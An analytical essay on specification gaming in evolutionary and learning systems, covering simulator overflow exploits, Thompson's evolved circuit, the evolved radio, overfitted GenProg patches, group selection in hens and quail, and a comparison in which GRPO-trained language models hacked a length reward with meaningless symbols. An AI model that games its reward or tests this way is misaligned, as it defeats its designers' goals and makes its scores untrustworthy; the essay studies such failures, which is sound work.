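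Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a number that grows too large can roll over to zero. The controllers produced an enormous force as the hook caught the cable, the calculation overflowed, and the program sometimes recorded a force of zero. This counted as the gentlest possible landing, although a real aircraft would have been subjected to the enormous force.

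Sims ran into simulator errors too. When he evolved swimmers, his program used the Euler method, which moves a simulation forward in short steps and treats the forces as constant within each one. This worked for ordinary movement, but errors built up during fast motion. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water on energy created by these errors.

In 2013, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such long steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out. The resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the program chose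 its time step.

Evolution on physical hardware does not need a simulator, but anything in the laboratory can then influence the fitness score. These influences are harder to check than a simulator, whose code the designer can read.

### Circuits that used the room

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search run on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array, whose logic cells a computer can rewire. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits, and gave it no clock. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The apparatus fed each candidate five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. Fitness was the absolute difference between the average totals for the two tones.

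A plain wire from input to output should score zero on this measure, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the instrument that added up the voltage gave slightly different readings for the two tones, so a wire that only passed the input through scored slightly above zero, and populations got stuck on that solution. Thompson corrected the readings with two constants that differ by about 0.7%, after which the wire scored zero. He mentions this only while explaining his formula, and Lehman and colleagues leave it out of their account, although it is the clearest exploit in the experiment.

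Thompson's search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, over two to three weeks, and produced a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays voltage over time. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected it through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

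According to the 2018 collection, this circuit works only at laboratory temperatures and relies on quirks of one chip, but Thompson's own measurements show weaker dependence on both. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range that the population had experienced during evolution. At 23.5°C and 43°C, which were outside that range, the output for one of the tones flickered for a small fraction of the time. When Thompson loaded the final population onto another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type. It succeeded for Thompson's purpose, which was to learn what evolution could do with raw silicon, but a manufacturer who needed thousands of identical parts would have had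 to reject it.

Chips like Thompson's are hard to study because test equipment can reach only a small part of them, as Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, complains. His alternative was a board of analogue switches into which a researcher can plug ordinary components. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report an attempt to evolve an oscillator on this board, a circuit that produces a steady wave by itself, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. For any output above 60 Hz, the fitness was

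$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right).$$

Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output and $f$ is its frequency, each averaged over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds, and $k$ is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal, and the bracketed term is largest when $f$ equals the target. A circuit with a frequency at or below 60 Hz scored only $a$. The experimenters set this limit to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, so they had already thought of one stray signal that might pass for an oscillation.

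The amplitude term $a$ allowed another exploit. Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, and in preliminary runs that rewarded only true oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. Bird and Layzell therefore describe rewarding amplitude even when the output was noise, which favoured amplifiers. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But on an oscilloscope, some high-fitness circuits showed only a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently become radios, amplifying signals from nearby computers that stayed stable long enough to score well in a two-millisecond test. The board's copper tracks served as an aerial, and the output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close to the circuit.

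The exploit depended on the criterion, the short sampling time and the computers in the room, so it doesn't fit neatly under one heading. Even the successful oscillators relied on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments on the board, circuits had used the oscilloscope attached to check them as a path to ground, and they failed as soon as the experimenter disconnected it.

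### Exploits and inventions

Some surprises in the collection were welcome. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, and began by evolving a large stock of gaits in simulation. Their program kept the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait would fill the slot for 0% on all six feet, but one did. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. The gait qualified partly because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot settled into its stride.

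In 2013, Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense whether to turn but not where the trail ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. One run produced an organism with a perfect score, and they found that it counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end of the trail.

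Lehman and colleagues put the step counter among the solutions that exceeded expectations, and Ellefsen's networks among the misspecified fitness functions. Yet both behaviours rely on a regularity in the test in place of information that is missing or unused. A fixed step count fails on a longer trail, and the reversing rule fails when the food items are shuffled. The classification differs because Ellefsen's team wanted animals that learned about objects, whereas Grabowski's team welcomed an organism that keeps track of distance.

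One reasonable way to check whether a candidate is an exploit is to change conditions that ought not to matter and see whether its performance survives. Feldt's brake fails this check because correcting the arithmetic removes its advantage, and the evolved radio would presumably fail if the computers were turned off. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots pass. They spun towards a lamp instead of steering smoothly, which looked inefficient, but spinning still worked at speeds where the textbook design failed and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

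The same check can show that a result that looks like cheating is valid. Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules, and the experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring. They tested every possible input, and the solution got them all right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. Feldt had also been suspicious of a result that seemed too good, and in his case there was a bug.

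Sims's towers would pass this check because they would fall over on any floor and in any accurate simulator. Falling does produce ground velocity, but Sims wanted locomotion. Varying irrelevant conditions catches faults in the test and the apparatus but can miss a fault in the criterion. It also requires somebody to decide which conditions are irrelevant. For example, whether Thompson's circuit passes depends on whether the choice of chip is part of the task.

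The radio is the hardest case to classify because its discoverers defended it, even though it isn't an oscillator. Bird and Layzell argue that the circuit built a new kind of sensor for itself, and that only one earlier device had done so. In that device, Gordon Pask's "ear" of 1958, metal threads grew through a chemical solution until they could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell reason that a candidate in a simulation can respond only to the influences that the programmer wrote in, so it can't discover others. They repeat the claim in an article written with Webster and Husbands (2003), which presents such devices as a path to interactive artworks that behave in new ways.

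So whether the radio is an exploit or an invention depends on the goal. Once somebody has fixed the goal, whether a candidate achieves it is a matter of fact, and an experiment can often settle it. Saying what the goal was takes judgement, though, and designers who say so only after seeing the result can relabel an exploit they like as an invention, which makes any count of exploits less reliable.

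### Counting cases

The case reports are strong evidence that gaming occurs. Their explanations are mostly secure too, because in many cases the researchers found a cause, removed it and saw the behaviour disappear. But the reports can't show how often gaming happens, because nobody knows how many uneventful searches the contributors ran and left out. Lehman and colleagues describe their selection as "greatest hits", and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, which gave people a reason to send in their most striking material. They take the abundance and diversity of the stories to suggest that surprise is common. It may well be, but 32 stories from several decades of work are consistent with one search in three going wrong, or one in three hundred.

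There are also reasons to think the published record leaves cases out. Papers conventionally report the final successful experiment as though it were the only one, omitting the failed criteria that came before it. A collection can also include only the cases that somebody noticed. The towers visibly fell over, Feldt's scores were implausibly good, and an oscilloscope revealed the radios. An exploit with a believable score and an ordinary appearance would have been reported as a success. The collection is therefore likely to over-represent exploits that are easy to catch.

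Bird and Layzell at least give the number of runs, 20, half of which succeeded. They don't say how many of the others produced radios, and one task on one board would be a poor guide to other searches anyway.

The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), gathers 26 accounts from a wider range of machine learning methods, including reinforcement learning and language models. Sixteen are newly documented, and the others come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions. With one exception, the editors left out staged demonstrations, in which researchers build a scenario to see whether a model will misbehave. The surprises arose while people were trying to do something else, so they are better evidence that such behaviour arises unprompted. They also count against the idea that gaming is peculiar to mutation and crossover.

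Dharna and colleagues go further and say their cases demonstrate that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. A curated set can't demonstrate that, for the reason given earlier. The sequel also isn't an independent check on the first collection, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped compile both.

In 2018 Lehman and colleagues proposed surveying digital evolution researchers about how often they are surprised. The survey would make it possible to calculate a rate, but it would depend on self-reports and miss every exploit that a researcher mistook for a success. To estimate how often searches are gamed, researchers would have to choose the set of runs in advance and check every winner against the intended goal, including those that appear to have met it.

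## Controlled experiments on programs, enzymes and hens

Automated program repair comes close to that design. A repair tool changes a buggy program until it passes a set of tests. Researchers run these tools on fixed lists of bugs and publish the patches, so others can check every accepted repair. Breeding experiments add a comparison between lines of animals selected for the same product in different ways.

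### Patches that pass the tests

GenProg, described in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), is a repair tool that evolves patches for C programs. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg concentrates its changes on the code that runs during the failing tests. It can delete a piece of code or copy one from elsewhere in the same program, but it never writes new code. Otherwise it works like any genetic algorithm, scoring each patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes. The search stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

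Lehman and colleagues describe some of the ways that programs evolved by this kind of search have passed tests without doing the intended task. One test of a sorting program checked only that no element of the output was out of order, and the program passed by returning an empty list. Another test compared a program's output with target files, and a candidate got a perfect score by deleting the files. When a test limited processor time, evolution produced programs that slept, since a sleeping program uses almost none.

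A programmer who read those patches would reject them at once. Less obvious failures went unnoticed for years, until Qi, Long and colleagues audited the published patches of GenProg and two other tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). RSRepair tries random patches rather than evolving them, and AE searches deterministically. GenProg and AE had been run on the same 105 defects, and RSRepair on 24 of them.

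| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues built the last tool, Kali, for comparison. It can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. For every patch they called incorrect, they had a test case that exposed the defect. The list of defects was fixed beforehand, so the table gives rates. GenProg had a correct patch for one in nine of the defects for which it had a patch that passed the tests.

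GenProg's 53 false successes have two sources. For 37 defects, none of the patches produced the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts missed this because they checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong. Qi and colleagues call such a check a "weak proxy". Scripts that checked the output would have caught these failures. For the other 16 defects, some patches produced the right output on every test input but were still wrong, so catching them required better test inputs.

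Most of the wrong patches worked by removing functionality. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. If a program crashes in a feature that the tests hardly use, removing the feature stops the crash without lowering the test score. But users lose the feature, and some of the patches also removed critical checks or introduced security holes.

These figures mainly measure how rare correct patches are among the patches that pass, given these tests and these permitted changes. They are a poor measure of how far evolution drives the score away from the goal, because RSRepair and Kali don't evolve anything and most of their patches that passed the tests were wrong too. For most of the defects, the unpatched program failed only one test, so a half-right patch could earn no extra credit. Qi and colleagues point out that a genetic search can easily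 turn into a random one under those conditions. The proxy still failed, but this kind of failure doesn't require generations of selection, because a tool that accepts the first candidate above a threshold will usually accept whichever passing candidate is easiest to find.

Qi and colleagues also reran the GenProg searches that had led to incorrect patches, this time with corrected scripts and added tests that those patches failed. GenProg produced no patches. This may have been because its search space contained few correct ones. The search space of another repair project, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were also in GenProg's search space.

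### Held-out tests

Smith and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, which students had submitted in an introductory programming course. Every assignment had two independent sets of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one set from the specification, and a tool generated most of the other from a reference solution. A repair tool could use one set to find a patch, and the other then served as a held-out test.

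Smith and colleagues made 62,240 repair attempts with GenProg, guiding it with between a quarter and all of the instructor's tests. About 26% of the attempts produced a patch that passed every test GenProg had been given. The median patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. TrpAutoRepair, later renamed RSRepair, had the same median and a slightly higher mean. These figures look much better than those from the audit, but the measure is more lenient, since Qi and colleagues would count a patch that fails a quarter of the held-out tests as wrong.

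One example shows how a patch can pass every test and still make a program worse. A student had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. The student's version failed for only one of the six possible orderings, with the largest number first and the smallest second. Guided by the generated tests, GenProg found a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests has a second number smaller than the first, and its input is 2, 0, 1, whose median comes third. The patched program therefore passes all six tests but gives the wrong answer for two of the six orderings, one more than the original.

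A second run, with a different random seed, produced a patch that returns the third number when none of the other conditions applies. This patch is correct for any three numbers. (Smith and colleagues fault both patches for keeping the student's equality checks, but if two of three numbers are equal, their value is the median.) Both patches pass all the tests, so GenProg had no basis for selecting the correct one.

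Because Smith and colleagues could vary the tests, they could also measure what made overfitting worse. A patch overfits if it passes the tests that guided the search but fails others that a correct program would pass. Patches overfitted less when GenProg had a larger share of the instructor's tests. Patches found with the instructor's tests also did far better on the generated tests than patches found with the generated tests did on the instructor's. Trimming the patches to their smallest working form made no difference to overfitting, and letting several patches for the same bug vote on the output made very little.

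Repair could also leave a program worse than before. TrpAutoRepair was more likely to do this when the program was better to begin with. Smith and colleagues contradict themselves about GenProg. In their conclusion they warn about programs that already pass most of their tests, but in a caption they write that GenProg breaks more than it fixes in programs that pass fewer than three quarters of them.

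The students overfitted as well. They could submit as often as they liked but learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. Their final versions often failed the held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' patches and the tools' patches. Overfitting to a pass count is evidently not unique to evolutionary search. However, the reference solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long and the programmers were beginners, so there is little reason to expect the 75% figure to hold for professional software.

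One response to weak tests is to generate more tests automatically. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports trying this in two ways on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in real Java programs. The extra tests often led to a different patch, but they weren't effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. This fits the GenProg reruns, because a new test can rule out a bad patch without making a good one easier to find. It also fits the median example, in which the generated tests were the weaker guide.

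Learning from human patches has helped more. Qi and colleagues cite Prophet, a repair tool that uses a large database of these patches to learn which features successful ones tend to have, then tries candidates with those features first. It found correct patches for 14 of the defects in GenProg's benchmark, while GenProg found them for two. Prophet could also consider patches that GenProg couldn't make, so the ranking doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a designer who can't write a complete test may do better by adding a second source of evidence about what good candidates look like. The audit is still well regarded in the field, and the software-testing conference ISSTA scheduled a most-influential-paper talk on it by Qi and colleagues in June 2025.

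### Why egg counts can reward aggression

GenProg scores every patch separately, but the number of eggs a hen lays in a shared cage depends partly on her cage mates, who may peck at her feathers or even kill her. An accurate egg count can therefore mislead a breeder.

Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a peaceful hen among peaceful cage mates lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen gets more of the food and lays 10 extra eggs, but each of her eight cage mates lays 3 fewer. In any cage that contains both types, each aggressive hen lays 13 more eggs than each peaceful one, because she gains 10 from the extra food and loses 3 fewer by having one fewer aggressive cage mate. A breeder who picks the best layers from each mixed cage will therefore always pick aggressive hens. Yet each aggressive hen lowers the cage's total by 14 eggs, since she lays 10 more and her cage mates lay 24 fewer. When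 the whole flock is aggressive, every hen lays 186 eggs a year instead of 200.

Geneticists call the 10 eggs the direct effect of the hen's genes and the 3 eggs lost by each cage mate the associative effect. In a cage of $n$ hens, a hen with direct effect $D$ and associative effect $A$ changes the total by

$$D + (n-1)A,$$

which here is $10 + 8 \times (-3) = -14$. If direct and associative effects tend to have opposite signs, selecting individuals can make the whole group worse. With GenProg the score at least rose while the goal suffered. Here even the average score falls, from 200 to 186. In the Price equation, the covariance between a hen's laying and her number of offspring is positive throughout, but the daughters lay less than their mothers did because they live among more aggressive hens.

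### Muir's hens

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir caged each sire family (the daughters of one cock) together and selected or rejected the whole family based on the group's performance. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*. The group's performance included the extra eggs a bully laid and any drop in laying she caused among her sisters.

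Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, add that the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. This measure divides the number of eggs by the number of hens initially placed in the cages, so early deaths lower it. Much of the gain probably came from hens surviving longer.

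The drop from 68% to 8.8% is the best-known result, but Muir kept his unselected control line in single-bird cages, so we can't tell from it how much mortality in group cages would have changed over those years without selection. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) addresses this problem by comparing Muir's group-selected line, the unselected control and a commercial strain side by side in both one-hen and twelve-hen cages. Muir and colleagues give the mortality in the twelve-hen cages at 58 weeks of age as 20% for the group-selected line, 54% for the control and 89% for the commercial strain.

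The commercial strain came from the same breeding stock as the control, but breeders had selected it for productivity in single-bird cages for another 20 years. In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by the group-selected hens and then the control. In twelve-hen cages, the group-selected hens laid the most. The breeders had improved productivity under the conditions in which they measured it, but the improvement didn't carry over to crowded cages.

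Later accounts often simplify this history. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* describes a coop where the most productive hens are also the most aggressive, so a farmer who breeds from them gets fewer eggs. The same mechanism appears in the nine-hen example, and it could operate wherever breeders score individual hens in shared cages. But the commercial strain's breeders scored hens that lived alone and so couldn't gain anything by pecking others. Aggression didn't lower a hen's score in those cages either, and some of it may have spread along with genes that raised laying. The comparison can't settle how the strain became so aggressive, since it included only one commercial line, and 20 years of commercial breeding may have changed that line in other ways.

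The mortality figures also depend on harsh test conditions. Craig and Muir left the hens' beaks intact and kept the birds in full light so that the pecking would show. Commercial producers usually trim beaks and dim the lights to prevent pecking, so the 89% figure does not represent the death rate on an ordinary egg farm of the time.

### Quail in family cages

Experiments on Japanese quail better isolate the effect of the selection method. Muir (2005), in *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs*, developed a statistical method for separating a bird's direct effect from its effect on its competitors. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises the test of it, in which breeders selected two lines of quail with limited access to food for weight at six weeks. In one line they used only the direct effects. After 23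 cycles its weight hadn't responded, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. In the other line they also counted the effects on cage mates, and weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch. Both estimates are only about twice their margins of error (0.15 deaths and 0.25 grams), so their direction is more certain than their size.

Muir and colleagues also describe the follow-up experiment reported in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. The breeders again selected for weight at about six weeks, using the same statistical model and cages of 16 birds for both lines. The only difference was that birds in one line shared cages with half-siblings and those in the other with randomly chosen birds. The half-sibling line responded about ten times as strongly, and the random line's response was indistinguishable from zero. Mortality was 6.6% among half-siblings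 and 8.5% among random cage mates.

The breeders kept the same fitness criterion and still scored birds individually. Family cages help because a bird with genes for aggression probably has aggressive siblings, whose attacks lower its weight. Its score therefore includes some of the harm that genes like its own do to other birds. No case report could have isolated this cause, because that requires comparing two lines that differ only in whether birds are caged with their families.

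Similar results in other species make it less likely that the effect is limited to caged birds. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments in which selecting whole groups changed population size in flour beetles and leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis*, while selecting individuals had no effect on either.

The lesson also applies to computer searches that test candidates in a shared environment, such as trading programs in one simulated market or robots that compete for the same floor space. In these searches, a designer can score whole groups to find out whether a candidate got a high score by doing the task well or by making the others do it badly. The lesson has little relevance to searches that test each candidate alone.

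### Enzymes and substitute substrates

Protein engineers also tend to select proteins under conditions that differ from those in which the proteins will be used. In directed evolution, they mutate the gene for an enzyme, have microbes produce the variants, measure each variant's activity and use the best as parents for the next round. A round can involve thousands of variants, so the measurement has to be quick. If the enzyme's intended substrate, the molecule it is supposed to act on, gives no visible signal, engineers often use a substitute that releases a dye when the enzyme cuts it.

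The field's rule of thumb is that you get what you select for. A mutation that helps the enzyme bind the dye will raise the reading, but it won't improve the enzyme's activity on the real substrate, which has no dye attached.

A screen for better cellulases, the enzymes that break down the cellulose in plants, may use a soluble substitute because natural cellulose is a solid and measuring how fast an enzyme digests it is slow. But an enzyme has to attach to the surface of solid cellulose and get hold of a chain before it can cut, and it can cut a dissolved substitute without doing either. Activity on the substitute is therefore a poor guide to activity on the solid, and a variant that does much better in the screen can be no better on straw. Engineers can guard against this by retesting the best variants on the real material, which serves as a held-out test. This account is based on practical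 experience rather than a measured rate of such failures.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

The quail results suggest that a criterion's safety can depend on how the search uses it. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison for language models, in which the same model was fine-tuned with the same reward, once with an evolution strategy and once with reinforcement learning.

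An evolution strategy differs from a genetic algorithm in that it keeps only one candidate from step to step. At each step, the program makes $N$ temporary copies of the model (30 in these experiments) and adds small random noise to every parameter of each copy. It scores the copies and moves the original model towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

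Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is how many standard deviations that copy's score is above or below the average of all the copies, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, keeps the parameters fixed while the model writes several answers to the same question, choosing each word with some randomness. It then updates the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

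The task was to answer questions concisely. If $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct answer, the reward was

$$R = -\,|\operatorname{len}(y) - \operatorname{len}(s)|,$$

where len is the number of characters. For the request "Name one primary color", the reference answer is "Red", so any three characters would earn the maximum. The reward is an open invitation to cheat, which makes it useful for comparing the two methods.

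Models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. They did this when training had little or no penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, but not when the penalty was larger. Qiu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with the evolution strategy, even though it had no such penalty. It earned about as much reward as GRPO, so weaker optimisation doesn't explain the difference. At similar rewards, its models also stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence (the usual measure of that distance) of 0.81, compared with 1.59 for GRPO.

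Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that an evolution strategy rewards the average performance of many slightly different models, so an exploit raises the reward only if it still works after small changes to the parameters. The second is that GRPO adds randomness at every word, which gives the model more chances to find a single symbol that raises the reward. The first reason resembles the way mutation can stop a fragile exploit from spreading in a population. Both are hypotheses, and Qiu and colleagues say direct evidence is still missing.

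The experiment was also small, with one model (Qwen-2.5-7B), one reward and four runs per setting. The detailed results for the evolution strategy cover two settings, or eight runs. If the method hacked the reward in 30% of runs, all eight would still be clean about 6% of the time. Qiu and colleagues treat the KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the original model's ability survives, so a fluent but wrong three-letter answer might not have stood out as hacking. They also developed the method that came out ahead, which is a good reason for others to repeat the comparison with different models and rewards.

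Even if the result holds up, it should protect designers only from exploits that small changes break. An evolution strategy would not have kept Karl Sims's search away from falling towers, because a slightly taller or shorter tower scores almost as well.

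## Evolution in which survival sets fitness

In the searches described so far, somebody measured the candidates, and selection favoured whatever scored well. When survival sets fitness, nobody measures the candidates, so there should be nothing to game. This is mostly true of Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that the ecologist Thomas Ray built in 1990, but Ray's results include an exception.

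### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. He started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could copy itself and do nothing else. Ray describes a cycle that then repeats without further help:

1. A program finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
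2. It requests a free block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
3. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor. The copy starts again from step 1, and the parent requests another block.
4. The simulator runs all the programs in rotation, giving each a short turn.
5. The simulator also introduces errors. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and another somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed. Now and then an instruction misfires, so that adding one adds two or nothing.
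6. Once the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom. A program moves up when it executes an instruction that produces an error, and down when it completes one of two difficult instructions. The reaper therefore mostly removes the oldest and the most error-prone.

The founder needs 839 processor steps to make its first copy. About 375 programs of its size fill the soup to the threshold, and after that the reaper must kill programs to make room for new ones. A program that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more descendants before the reaper reaches it, which is enough for evolution to improve the code. The smallest self-copier Ray found had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the founder.

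### Parasites and cheaters

Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing.

The ecologies depended on how programs find their own parts. To jump, a Tierran program gives a short pattern of digits instead of a numbered address, and the processor goes to the nearest complementary pattern, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. The simulator prevents programs from writing over one another but lets them read and run one another's code.

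In Ray's example of how a parasite arises, one flipped bit turns the marker of the copying routine (1100) into the marker for the end of the program (1110). The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a daughter that lacks the copying routine. The daughter cannot reproduce alone, but when it is beside an ordinary program, its call for a copying routine finds the neighbour's, which copies the daughter. Copying 45 instructions instead of 80 saves about 350 steps for each offspring, because the founder's copying loop takes ten steps per instruction.

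The parasite does not directly harm its host, but competes with it for space. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to reproduce. Their failed calls count as errors, so the reaper removes them, and the hosts recover. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live on the resistant programs. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control, and it overwrites the parasite's record of its location and length. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite.

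Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. "Social" programs of 61 instructions then evolved in this population. They could reproduce only in groups, because each relied on a neighbour of the same kind to catch a jump and pass it on. Finally, cheaters of 27 instructions appeared between the social programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next. The sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

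Every one of these tricks works at the expense of another program. None of them is an exploit in the sense of a high score without the wanted result, because there was no score and Ray had not asked for a result that parasites failed to deliver. What he hoped for was diversity, and parasites seem to have increased it. He started one community with hosts of 20 different sizes and no mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes were left, counting the parasite. (He appears to have made this comparison only once.)

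### The program that asked for double

One program does look like an exploit, and Ray explains its trick in an appendix. It appeared after 15 billion instructions, in a run where each program's turn on the processor was as long as the program itself. Ray made turns proportional to size so that selection wouldn't favour long or short programs, since an instruction is then equally likely to run in either.

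But the simulator measured a program's size by the memory it had claimed. The new program was 36 instructions long. After measuring itself, it doubled the result and claimed a block of 72, so it got twice the processor time its length entitled it to. Its copying loop had to count down twice for every instruction copied, which accounted for three of the loop's 18 steps. With the extra processor time, copying an instruction used the equivalent of three steps of the program's fair share, compared with ten for the founder. Part of that gain came from a separate improvement to the loop. The wasted memory was only a small disadvantage, because a fuller soup makes the reaper remove all programs sooner.

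Claimed memory was Ray's proxy for length, and this program did well on the proxy without being long. So the claim that there is nothing to game without a fitness criterion is slightly too strong. The designer of such a world still has to ration processor time and memory by something the simulator can measure, and often wants the rationing to serve a purpose, in this case neutrality between sizes. Selection can favor programs that do well on the measurement without serving that purpose, just as it can favor programs that score well without meeting a goal. The harm was small here because Ray wanted little from the rule, and he reports the trick as an adaptation.

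### What the designer still decides

Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that little was predefined "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That exception covers a lot, because the operating system controls disturbances, the allocation of processor time, the size of the soup, the spatial distribution of the programs and the rates of three kinds of mutation, according to the *documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998).

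Some of these settings affect which program lengths selection favours. Selection favours short programs when every program gets a turn of the same length, and long ones when turns grow faster than program length. One run under the second rule produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Other settings affect whether a population survives. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) reports that two communities died out despite selection for survival, after their programs had grown about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. Hardly any program could then produce an accurate copy, and the last ones left sterile offspring.

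The instruction set matters most, because in ordinary machine code almost any random change breaks the program. Ray reduced this problem by giving Tierra only 32 instructions and by using patterns in place of numerical addresses. He calculated that the language of Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a shared memory, has about $10^{11}$ distinct instructions if the numbers attached to them are counted. He admitted that, because his first design worked, he didn't know which of its features were essential.

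Later work removed both the founder and the reaper. *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, starts with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. A program repeatedly picks two strings, joins them end to end, runs the result as code that can rewrite itself, and splits it again. None of the initial strings can copy itself and the program doesn't score them, yet self-copying programs appeared and took over in about 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. None arose in another minimal language, although the researchers could write one by hand. The designers' choice of language may therefore determine whether any evolution occurs.

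None of these choices lets a designer select for a particular task. They can be used to make Tierran programs longer, shorter or more short-lived, but not to make them sort a list. Ray called the programs "wild" algorithms that do no useful work. He proposed inserting application code into their genomes and giving each program processor time according to how well that code performed.

### Paying organisms to compute

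Avida, another world of self-copying programs, uses a reward of this kind. As in Tierra, an organism is a program that has to copy itself, and it leaves more descendants if it copies itself faster. But the designer also pays bonus processor time to organisms that carry out logical operations on numbers they read from their surroundings. What counts for selection is roughly

$$\text{rate of copying} = \frac{\text{processor time received}}{\text{steps needed per copy}}.$$

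The designer controls part of the numerator, and the organism determines everything else. Suppose an organism needs 400 steps to copy itself, and an added operation takes 400 more. If the bonus doubles its processor time, the organism reproduces no faster than before. If the bonus multiplies its processor time by 32, it reproduces 16 times as fast.

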